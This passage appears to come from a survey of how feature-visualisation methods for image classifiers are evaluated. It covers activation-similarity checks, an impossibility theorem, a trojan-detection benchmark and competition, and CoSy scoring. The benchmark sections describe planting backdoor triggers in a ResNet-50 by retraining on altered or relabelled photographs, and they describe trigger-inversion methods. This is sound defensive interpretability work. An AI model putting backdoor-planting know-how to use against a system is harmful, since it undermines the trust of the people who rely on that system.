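Zhou and colleagues recognise that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. Fel and colleagues excluded learned generators because of this concern, which remains even when the images produce equal activation. For example, a generator could add snow to every husky without changing the activation. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test VITAL, so there is no direct comparison between the strongest methods of 2025 and 2026.

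### Running time

Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to process the reference photographs. They report 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion, depending on its settings. At these rates, generating one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 11 hours with VITAL and 6 to 8 hours with MACO.

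The time given for DeepInversion could be for one image or for a batch of 64. At one image per class, 1,000 classes would take 17 to 50 hours on the first reading and less than an hour on the second, which would make DeepInversion by far the fastest method instead of the slowest. Since DeepInversion needs large batches to work well, the time per batch divided by the number of images in it would be the fairer measure.

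Images of inner units take longer to generate because VITAL also has to compute relevance. Each takes two to three minutes, so visualising all 2,048 channels in ResNet50's last block would take roughly 70 to 100 hours. MACO is 12 to 17 seconds faster for class images, but this hardly matters given how much more recognisable VITAL's images are. Running time could determine which method to use in a survey of tens of thousands of inner units.

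These times leave out preparation. VITAL needs suitable photographs, and Görgün and colleagues chose its layer weights separately for different networks. For example, the final block counts 100 times as much as the others for DenseNet121, but only a tenth as much for ViT-L-32. MACO needs the average magnitudes, which have to be computed only once. EnergyDPS uses an existing diffusion model and needs no training for new features, but it has to run that model through many steps for every image. Zhou and colleagues describe it as slower and needing more memory than methods that optimise an image directly.

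## Checking whether a network processes visualisations as it processes photographs

A picture can look like a husky and strongly activate a network's husky unit but still mislead, because it may activate that unit through earlier units that photographs of huskies hardly activate. It then shows a way of activating the husky unit that plays little part when the network processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) turned this concern into a check that needs no human judges. If a picture made for the husky unit is to explain how the network recognises huskies, it should activate the same units as husky photographs do, in every layer on the way to the output.

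### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures of output units because each output unit has a known target, so photographs that should activate it are easy to find. For a hidden unit, one could use the photographs that activate it most, but these may not be a fair sample of what it responds to. However, results for output units may not carry over to hidden units, which are the ones researchers most need pictures of.

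In each layer, the researchers measured three similarities:

- between two photographs of the same class, as the ceiling
- between two photographs of different classes, as the floor
- between a photograph of a class and a synthetic picture made for that class's output unit

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks a layer's activations from strongest to weakest for each image and compares the two rankings. For n activations without ties, it is

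ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an activation's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Ranks suit this comparison because optimised images often activate units far more strongly than photographs do, and a uniform increase leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose a layer has only five units, with these activations:

| Unit | Cat photograph A | Cat photograph B | Flower photograph | Synthetic cat picture |
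|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 70 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

For photograph A, the units rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. For photograph B, they rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four units differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for photograph A and the flower, and 0.3 for photograph A and the synthetic picture. On the floor-to-ceiling scale, the synthetic picture scores (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.17, so in this layer it resembles a cat photograph only slightly more than a flower does.

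Real layers are much bigger. The researchers used Inception V1, in which they counted 138 layers and sub-layers. The largest produces 802,816 numbers per image. They estimated that comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified, since those don't show what the class's unit responds to.

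### The result for Inception V1

The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a picture made for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity, cosine similarity and ordinary correlation, gave the same pattern.

A reviewer suggested that the synthetic pictures might fail only because they are unlike anything in the training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the photographs that set the floor and ceiling with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, while NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. If unfamiliarity were the explanation, the network should also have processed two NINCO photographs of the same class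 differently. Except in the last few layers, it processed them much more similarly than it processed a synthetic picture and a photograph.

This rules out unfamiliar subjects as the cause, but not unfamiliar patterns of pixels, because NINCO images are still photographs, with the usual mixture of coarse and fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic pictures may simply be further from ImageNet than NINCO is. Whatever the reason for the difference, the synthetic pictures would still be poor evidence of how the network handles a photograph.

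The layout of the images may account for some of the gap. The correlation covers every position in a layer, so it depends on where features appear as well as which features appear. Photographs of any class tend to have their subject near the middle, while optimised images often repeat an eye or a wheel across the frame. An optimised image could therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places and score no better than a photograph of something else. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

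Comparing the synthetic pictures with photographs of other classes, which the published analysis doesn't do, would also help to explain low scores. A picture may score low because it has lost what is specific to its class, or because all synthetic pictures share some peculiarity that lowers their similarity to every photograph. In the invented example, the synthetic cat picture has a correlation of 0.7 with the flower photograph, more than twice its correlation with the cat, so it does fail. If its correlation with the flower had been −0.4, its score would still have been 0.17, but the layer would clearly have represented it as more like a cat than a flower.

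Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers whose floor and ceiling differed by less than 0.01, but the scores for some of the remaining layers may also be uncertain. With a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.12, an error of 0.005 in the picture's similarity would change its score by 0.25. They smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers to reduce this noise, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the value for any one layer.

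From these results, the researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. That conclusion is broad for a test of one network, ten output units and a method that was seven years old at the time, and the researchers acknowledge that other networks might behave differently. A safer conclusion is that the most widely used method failed a reasonable test on the network for which its developers had tuned it.

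### What a unit's extremes reveal about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also altered a network so that a unit's visualisation changed completely while the network's behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. This required deliberate tampering, but they proved a theorem that applies to untampered networks.

Activation maximisation can also be run in reverse to find the image that activates a unit least. Suppose both searches work perfectly and the user knows the unit's activation for both images. According to the theorem, the user still cannot reliably predict the unit's activation for any other image, unless they already know that the unit computes a very restricted kind of function.

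Two simple units show why. Let the only possible images be plain grey squares with a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit: max(0, 2x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit: min(1, 2x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 for the black square and a maximum of 1 for the white one, so both can have the same two visualisations. But for a mid-grey square, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. Someone who has seen only the two visualisations can't tell which unit they belong to. The safest prediction for mid-grey is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in either case. The units also differ at other brightnesses. Averaged over all brightnesses, the first gives 0.25 and the second 0.75.

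The second unit reaches its maximum for every square from mid-grey upwards, so a search might return light grey instead of white. To avoid this, the first unit can rise in a straight line to 0.01 at mid-grey and then to 1 at white, while the second rises to 0.99 at mid-grey and then to 1 at white. Each unit then has its minimum and maximum at exactly one brightness, and the best prediction for mid-grey can still be wrong by 0.49.

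To state the theorem formally, let f be a unit's activation as a function of the image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect pair of visualisations provides

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which are the least and most activating images and the activations they produce. Let D be any rule, human or mechanical, that turns these four items into a prediction for every image. One such rule ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. It can never be wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2.

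**Theorem.** For every rule D and every function f in the class, there is a function f′ in the same class with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller worst error than the midpoint rule, which doesn't use the pictures. This holds for the class of all functions and for each of several narrower classes: functions that neural networks can compute, functions that result from training a network to minimise its expected error, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall.

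The proof uses a pair like the grey-square units. For any f, one can build two functions with the same Φ, one equal to f_min halfway between x_min and x_max and the other equal to f_max there. The rule D receives the same four items for both, so it makes the same prediction. That prediction must be at least half the range away from f_min or f_max, because no number is closer than that to both.

A second theorem concerns the easier task of telling whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and the mid-grey square shows that success can't be guaranteed here either. Restricting the functions helps only in extreme cases. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the unavoidable error falls from half the range to a quarter. A known limit on how steeply the function can change helps if the limit is low enough. In the grey-square example, a unit that rises from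 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1 must follow a straight line, so every value is known. If the slope can be up to 2, both original units are possible again.

Complete prediction is guaranteed only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. With two inputs, it can fail even for a weighted sum. For example, 0.9·dog + 0.1·car and 0.1·dog + 0.9·car share both extremes, since each is 0 for an empty street and 1 for an image that is both a dog and a car, yet a dog alone gives 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The paper's appendix lists a weighted sum whose minimum lies at (0, 0) among the cases where the function can be recovered. This seems to be a mistake, since this pair is a counterexample, but correcting it strengthens the negative result.

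The theorem assumes that each input value is bounded separately, as pixel values are. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a penalty or a different limit could help with weighted sums. If the limit applies to the overall size of the input, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, the best input is proportional to the weights. It would be about 0.99 dog and 0.11 car for the first sum and the reverse for the second, so the two pictures would differ. However, hidden units in deep networks are not weighted sums of pixels, so this solution is of limited use for them.

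### Guarantees and average usefulness

Borowski and colleagues found that people who studied synthetic images picked the more activating photograph 82% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what can be guaranteed. For every unit that a person interprets correctly, there is a possible unit with the same extremes that the same person would interpret wrongly. But that second unit may not exist in any trained network, and the theorem does not establish how often such units occur.

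Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. They reasonably argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, since networks ordinarily contain units that stay inactive until their input is strong and units that soon reach their maximum. Estimating how common the counterexamples are would require a theory of what training produces on realistic data, which nobody has.

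They also write that an observer currently cannot know in advance whether they will read a given unit correctly. That is true if the observer has only the pictures, but anyone with access to the network can record the unit's activations on a few hundred photographs and see whether the predictions hold. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to rely on synthetic images alone, but it gives little reason to avoid looking at them. The researchers similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with photographs and other evidence.

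The theorem also applies to photographs, since two functions can share their ten most activating photographs and still behave differently on the rest. It therefore gives no reason to prefer natural exemplars. It is consistent with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that people's accuracy fell sharply for less extreme photographs, with both kinds of reference image.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to read, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1 for which human accuracy was available. They started from each unit's 20 top photographs, ran activation maximisation for 512 steps, and measured the angle between successive gradients. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the angle is 0. People tended to predict units better when the angles were smaller at the start of the search (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001), but the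 relation weakened when the researchers included later steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line overall, had no relation to human accuracy (0.02, p = 0.86). Only one of several measures succeeded, so the evidence is thin, and the researchers call it preliminary.

### What passing the check would mean

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. Their example is a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cow. A randomly chosen photograph of the right class would also pass, because its expected score equals the ceiling. The researchers note that natural exemplars pass by definition because they are photographs. The check can therefore compare synthetic methods with each other, but it can't show whether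 synthetic images or exemplars are better.

Whether a visualisation needs to pass this check depends on its purpose. A line drawing of a cat lacks fur texture and natural colour, so it would probably activate the early layers differently from a photograph, yet it could still show that a unit responds to pointed ears. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in low-level features can be harmless. They put more weight on the middle and later layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects and more complex things, but the visualisations also failed in many of the middle layers. This is a serious problem for explaining how the network gets from a photograph to "cat". It matters less when the visualisations are used only to get a rough idea of what activates the output unit, and that idea is then checked on photographs.

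Geirhos and colleagues warn that the rise in similarity in the last third of Inception V1 doesn't prove that visualisations and photographs reached those layers by the same path. Later layers carry more information about the class, and every visualisation in the test had been optimised for a class score, so some convergence near the output is expected.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images with only sparse marks on a white canvas, optimised until a model's representation of them closely matched its representation of a chosen photograph. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into the photograph, the similarity to the photograph's representation often dropped sharply and recovered only when the blend was close to the photograph. The two images evidently produce similar representations from different visual content. The same blending could be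 an easy extra test for feature visualisations, provided that researchers also blend pairs of ordinary photographs for comparison, since blending photographs of two different cats may lower the similarity as well.

A stronger test would intervene in the network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does this for heatmap methods. It measures how close each layer's activations stay to those for the original image, and separately intervenes to test whether the computation depends on the same internal features. For a synthetic cat picture, one could switch off the units that cat photographs activate most and see whether the picture's cat score falls as much as a photograph's does. If it hardly fell, the score would depend on other units, even if the activations looked similar.

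### Newer methods and the missing results

Geirhos and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new visualisation method run their check on it. None of the papers that introduced the prominent methods of 2025 and 2026 seems to report doing so. Görgün and colleagues don't cite the check in their paper on VITAL, and Zhou and colleagues judge EnergyDPS by other criteria. In heatmap research, at least some authors run such checks on their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies a randomisation check to the heatmaps it proposes.

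The VITAL paper's closest equivalent to this check is a two-dimensional map of ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. Photographs of each breed form a separate cluster on the map. VITAL's pictures fall in the middle of the right clusters. DeepInversion's pictures also fall in the right clusters, although they are hard to recognise as dogs. The pictures made with the older Fourier method all fall on a single point far from any photograph. This last result agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues found for a method of the same family, but the map covers only one late layer, and such maps distort distances.

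VITAL would probably do well on the full check, partly because it optimises its images to match the activations of real photographs. It could still fail, because its loss ignores where in the image each activation occurs, while the rank correlation compares activations position by position. A pass in the layers it matches would mostly confirm that the optimisation had worked, much as its near-perfect accuracy on the target network does.

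A fairer version of the check would test only blocks that the optimisation did not try to match. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough to produce high-quality images. Someone could make images that way and then apply the check to the blocks in between. If the images activated those blocks as photographs do, the agreement would be evidence about the network's processing, because the method would not have directly forced it.

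## Searching for triggers planted in a network

Comparing activations can show that a network processes a picture differently from a photograph, but not whether someone who studies the picture learns anything true about the network. To test that, experimenters need a fact about the network that they know for certain and the people studying the pictures don't. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created such facts by training an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain thing, the *trigger*, appears in a photograph. They then tested whether visualisations helped people work out what the trigger was. Security researchers call this kind of hidden rule a trojan or backdoor.

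The benchmark therefore measures how useful a method is for finding faults. This is a narrower aim than describing what a unit responds to, but there is good reason to prefer synthetic images to natural exemplars for it. Suppose a network mistakes anything with a smiley sticker for a bullfrog. If no photograph in the dataset has such a sticker, the photographs that most activate the bullfrog unit will probably all show bullfrogs, but activation maximisation could in principle produce an image of the smiley.

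### Twelve planted triggers

The benchmark has four triggers of each of three kinds:

- *Patches* are small pictures pasted into a photograph (a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry).
- *Styles* change the whole photograph, redrawing it in the manner of another image (a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain).
- *Natural features* are objects already in the photograph (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut).

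The researchers chose at random which wrong answer each trigger would produce, so a fork leads to "cicada" and an apple to "bucket". Two of the patches and two of the styles should work only in photographs of one class. The green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should have no effect on photographs of other classes.

Casper and colleagues planted the triggers by continuing to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a small share of the photographs altered or relabelled. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. In new photographs, the patch and style triggers produced the intended wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time, while the object triggers did so only 31% to 43% of the time.

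This training deliberately makes output units polysemantic. The network's bullfrog unit now responds to both bullfrogs and smileys, much as the invented dog-car unit responds to dogs and cars. In this case, the people who trained the network know about the second meaning because they planted it.

### Nine methods and a thousand readers

The researchers tested seven existing versions of synthesis methods and two new ones:

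- *Feature visualisation* is activation maximisation with hand-made constraints. Two of the four versions build the image from waves, as in Olah and colleagues' 2017 method (Fourier). The other two use a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (CPPN), which favours smooth shapes. One version of each maximises the output unit of the affected class, and the other maximises ten units in the layer before it.
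- *TABOR* comes from security research. It searches for a pattern that changes the network's answer, with penalties on the pattern's size.
- The *adversarial patch* method optimises a patch to produce the affected class when pasted at random places in various photographs.
- *Robust feature-level adversaries* are patches of the same sort drawn by an image generator. One version adjusts the generator's internal activations. The other, new in 2023, retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches.
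- *SNAFUE*, also new, starts from such synthetic patches and searches about 265,000 photographs for ones that activate the network similarly. It keeps those that work best as patches.

Each method made 100 images per trigger and kept the ten that best met its objective. Participants saw these ten and chose which of eight options the images resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Each method had its own group of 100 crowd workers, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. Nobody could join more than one group, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed an easy check question.

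Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Averaging the published results for each trigger gives these success rates:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, output unit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, output unit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
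| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust adversaries, adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Robust adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best single method covers 39% of the range between the 12.5% floor and the 100% ceiling, and the Fourier pictures cover none of it. The three leading methods all build on robust feature-level adversaries, which Casper had developed earlier with other colleagues. Crowd workers choosing from fixed options are much harder to sway than a researcher comparing pictures by eye, but the researchers still chose the triggers and settings. They tuned TABOR for these triggers and ran feature visualisation with an existing software library.

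Casper and colleagues put the standard error for a single trigger at no more than five points. That reflects only the number of people, but all 100 people in a group saw the same ten pictures, so a method's average depends heavily on which triggers suit it. If the twelve triggers are treated as a sample of possible triggers, the best method's ten-point lead over CPPN pictures of the output unit has a standard error of about ten points, so another dozen triggers could easily reverse it. The same method's 36-point lead over the Fourier pictures has a standard error of about 11 points and looks reliable.

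#### Why feature visualisation did badly

The Fourier method had helped people predict activations in the Tübingen experiments, but it failed here. One likely reason is that its picture of the bullfrog unit can show a bullfrog. That fairly represents what usually activates the unit, but this test gives credit only for showing the unusual cause, so a low score doesn't mean that the picture is unfaithful. The software's settings may also have contributed, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for Inception V1 don't transfer to other networks.

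The results for inner units are harder to interpret because of how the researchers picked them. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled each unit's activation in turn, and kept the ten units whose doubling raised the class score most on average. In a ResNet-50 the class score is a weighted sum of these activations, so doubling a unit adds its weight times its activation. Suppose one unit has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 2. Another responds only to smileys and has a weight of 3, but its average activation is 0.01 because hardly any validation photographs contain a smiley. Doubling adds 1.0 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the procedure would miss the unit that carries the trigger.

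Casper and colleagues suggest instead that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that pictures of many single units are distracting. Both explanations may be right. Some optimisation runs for hidden units also failed and returned plain grey images. The 12% and 24% are therefore weak evidence against pictures of hidden units in general.

#### Styles and the forced choice

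No method reliably revealed a style. Averaged over the nine methods, people identified the style correctly 14% of the time, although these triggers were among the strongest. The strength of a trigger evidently doesn't determine how easy it is to find. The elephant skin style changed the network's answer in every test image and the sandwich in only 37%, yet with three of the methods at least 96% of people identified the sandwich. Some of the failures may have occurred because a method that draws a small patch can hardly show a change to a whole photograph. The comparison between kinds of trigger also isn't perfectly fair, because the answer options were words for the objects but images for the patches and styles.

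TABOR's 27% is the best result for styles, but its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option slightly more than the wrong ones. People who must choose an option will use any slight resemblance, and since everyone sees the same pictures, their errors don't cancel out. Resemblance to a wrong option can also lower a method's score. For the fork, only 1% of people chose correctly with the retrained generator's pictures, far below chance, while 98% did with the adjusted generator's. A control group that saw pictures made for an untampered network would give a better baseline for each trigger than the 12.5% expected by chance.

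#### What combining the methods added

Showing people all the pictures together gave the highest average, but the gain over the best single method was under two points and not statistically significant. The methods complement each other more than this small gain suggests. With CPPN pictures of the output unit, 97% of people found the smiley but only 1% found the strawberry, while 69% found the strawberry with the retrained generator's pictures. The published results imply that the average would have been 72% if people had always known which method to trust.

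That figure relies on perfect hindsight and will be somewhat inflated by luck, but the gap between 72% and 49% is large. With the full set of pictures, only 35% identified the strawberry, so the misleading pictures apparently outweighed the helpful ones. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods rather than searching for a single best one. The results support this, provided the user can tell which method is working, for example by pasting the suspected trigger into a few photographs and checking the network's answer.

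#### Automated scoring

The researchers also tried replacing the participants with CLIP. It measures the similarity s of a visualisation to each of the eight options and converts the similarities into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(c·sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(c·sⱼ)

Here c is a constant that sets how sharply CLIP favours the closest option. The score is the probability CLIP gives the right answer, averaged over the ten pictures. For inner units, the score instead comes from the single picture that produced CLIP's most confident prediction. No method averaged more than 21%, and the researchers concluded that human trials remain the better standard.

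The comparison may understate CLIP's ability, because the two scores count success differently. If CLIP always gave the right option a probability of 30% and each of the other seven 10%, its top choice would be correct every time, but it would score only 0.30. A person who was equally unsure but chose correctly would score 1. People also saw all ten pictures at once and could combine hints from them, whereas CLIP judged each picture separately. Comparing CLIP's top choice for the whole set with people's choices would be fairer.

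### Heatmaps that could see the trigger

Heatmaps can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the images they are applied to. Casper and colleagues therefore tested them on an easier task, marking a patch trigger already pasted into 100 photographs. They applied 16 heatmap methods to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and scored each heatmap by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

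The baseline was an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image and has no access to the network. Five of the 16 methods did somewhat better than the baseline on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes.

This is a poor result for methods meant to show what influenced a decision, though the mask may be too strict. The network doesn't have to use the whole patch, and might recognise a smiley by its eyes. The patch fills about 8% of the image. A heatmap that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would get a correlation of only 0.48, even if the network used only that quarter. The patch's square shape may have helped occlusion, because covering regions tends to produce blocky maps that fill a square well. Even so, a method that can't beat an edge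 detector gives an engineer little help in spotting a pasted sticker. Other heatmap benchmarks, which delete the marked pixels or use synthetic scenes, avoid some of these difficulties.

### The competition and the four secret triggers

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest built on the same network and held for a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Its first challenge was to beat the 49% on the twelve known triggers, with a new group of 100 crowd workers for each entry. Four entries qualified for the final report:

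1. Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the retrained generator. It discourages patches that resemble the affected class, and also uses differences between the tampered network's predictions and those of an untampered one.
2. Moore and colleagues' FEUD optimises a patch, has CLIP describe it in words, and passes both to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch more realistically. If the description is wrong, the result may be a convincing picture of the wrong thing.
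3. Nicolson's TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures, which was allowed because *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had invited captions.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation optimises pixels with very light constraints and rewards variety among the images. They found that maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind the class's ordinary features, which supports the bullfrog explanation above.

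TextCAVs begins with a simple learned conversion from CLIP's internal representation to the activations h of a layer in the network under study. It turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction v among those activations and computes

sensitivity = v · ∂f/∂h

where f is the score of the affected class. A positive value means that shifting the activations slightly towards "carrot" raises the score. TextCAVs does the same with an untampered network and lists the five words whose sensitivity differs most between the two.

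The second challenge used four more triggers, all objects, which the organisers had kept secret. Entrants had to name them without any options to choose from. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, gave them one guess per trigger and allowed any means of finding the answer. The table shows each guess, with the affected class in brackets:

| Entrant | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
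|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is strong evidence that the methods can reveal such triggers. Nobody is likely to connect a coho salmon with a chair by luck, and the chair was the weakest trigger, changing the network's answer only 17.6% of the time. For some of the wrong guesses, Nguyen may have been looking at ordinary features of the classes, since boxing gloves go with a punching bag and a barrel looks like a drum.

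Having people name a trigger themselves removes most of the help that multiple choice gives. A vague brown shape can be enough to pick "fork" over seven other words, but would hardly make anyone think of a fork unprompted. But someone then has to judge the answers, and the organisers accepted "flowerpot" for a potted plant. The two challenges also ranked the entries differently. Nicolson came third with the crowd workers but named all four secret triggers, and Tagade and Rumbelow came last but named three.

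This doesn't show that naming is easier than choosing, because the secret triggers included no styles and the people naming them were the developers, who knew their own tools and could follow up a hunch. The difference suggests that the crowd's score partly measures how easily someone new to the method can understand its output, while the developers' score measures what an expert can learn from it. Someone who plans to examine a network personally might reasonably care more about the developers' score.

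The two entries that found everything are also the only two for which Casper and colleagues describe a comparison with an untampered network. Such a comparison removes the ordinary features of a class almost automatically, because both networks share them. But finding what has changed between two networks is a different task from studying one network alone. A researcher studying the hidden units of a network trained in the ordinary way has no clean copy to compare it with.

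### How far a planted trigger resembles a real feature

Casper and colleagues describe the benchmark as "only a single perspective" on the usefulness of interpretability tools, and the competition report calls tests of this kind a basic sanity check. Planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong link to the output, so faults that a network has learned by itself may be much harder to find. The researchers also chose triggers that the general public would recognise. None of them resembles a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, which some units found by Olah and colleagues respond to.

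The methods also start from the affected output, which narrows the search a lot. A user who suspected a fault somewhere in an ImageNet classifier would have to examine 1,000 outputs, or 10,000 pictures at ten per output. Most of those pictures would be for classes with no planted trigger, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often people would see a trigger where there is none.

A network can also have faults that nobody planted, so the known answer may not be the only right one. In a separate experiment, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to look for such faults and found that a picture of a cat can make the network label a photocopier as a printer. They tested 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, at least one natural patch made the network choose the intended wrong class in at least one photograph. When they added the four planted patches to the photographs that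 SNAFUE searches, only two appeared among its ten best results. A picture that reveals an unplanted fault may be accurate and useful, but it counts as an error in the benchmark.

Hidden units pose a more basic difficulty, because planting a trigger determines what the network does when a fork appears, but not how the computation is divided among the hidden units. Success on this benchmark therefore shows that a method can expose a cause of an output. This gives some reason to trust the method's pictures of hidden units, but doesn't test them directly. A direct test would require units built from a known function, which researchers have used mainly to score verbal descriptions.

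### Use since the competition

Developers of visualisation methods seem to have made little use of the benchmark since 2024. Neither Görgün and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues appear to report results on it, although their methods, VITAL and EnergyDPS, would be obvious candidates. VITAL's class pictures would probably do poorly, because their reference photographs come from the class itself and would seldom contain the trigger. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) applied their method to chest X-rays and ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and report that in early results it gave reasonable explanations and helped with debugging.

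*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes FEUD as designed for patches and less successful with other kinds of trigger, especially styles. It also calls trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from the network's behaviour, arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Entrants mainly had to determine whether a network had been tampered with, and a program can use a reconstructed pattern to detect tampering even if no person would recognise the pattern.

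A reconstructed pattern may not be the trigger. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, points out that existing inversion methods can't guarantee that they recover more than an adversarial perturbation, a pattern that happens to change the network's answer. *DISTIL* uses a diffusion model to limit the search, much as a learned generator limits activation maximisation. Even a recognisable cause of a wrong answer doesn't prove tampering. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass.

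## Scoring verbal descriptions of units

A planted trigger tests what a method reveals about a network's output. To test a method on a hidden unit, researchers can describe the method's pictures of that unit in words and check whether the description predicts the unit's activation. For example, a person or a program might describe the photographs that activate the unit most, or a synthetic image, as "dalmatians". Researchers can then run pictures of dalmatians and of other things through the network and check whether the unit responds more strongly to the dalmatians.

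This works for exemplars, synthetic images and methods that produce words directly, such as Network Dissection, so it puts very different methods on one scale. VITAL's free-naming task compared people's words with the name of a class. A hidden unit has no such name, so here the words are scored against its recorded activations.

The score depends on the describer as well as the picture. When a description fails, the picture may have been misleading, the describer may have misread it, or there may be no words for what it shows. Even a good description probably loses some information. In Gu and colleagues' test on bird photographs, the language model did slightly worse with a verbal description of a unit than with the unit's top photographs.

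### CoSy: turning the words back into pictures

A description can name anything, and no dataset has labelled photographs of everything. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solve this by having an image generator draw the description:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model and generate a set of images, for instance 50.
2. Record the unit's activations for these images and for a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation photographs of the dataset on which the network was trained.
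3. Measure how far the first set of activations lies above the second.

For the third step they use two formulas. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs, each made of one generated and one control image, in which the generated image activates the unit more. Guesswork gives about 0.5, and 1 means that every generated image beats every control image. The mean activation difference (MAD) also takes the size of the gap into account:

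MAD = (mean of generated − mean of control) / standard deviation of control

Suppose the control photographs give 0, 1, 2 and 5, and three generated images give 3, 4 and 6. The generated image has the higher value in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The generated images have a mean of 4.33, and the controls have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the MAD is (4.33 − 2) / 2.16 = 1.08.

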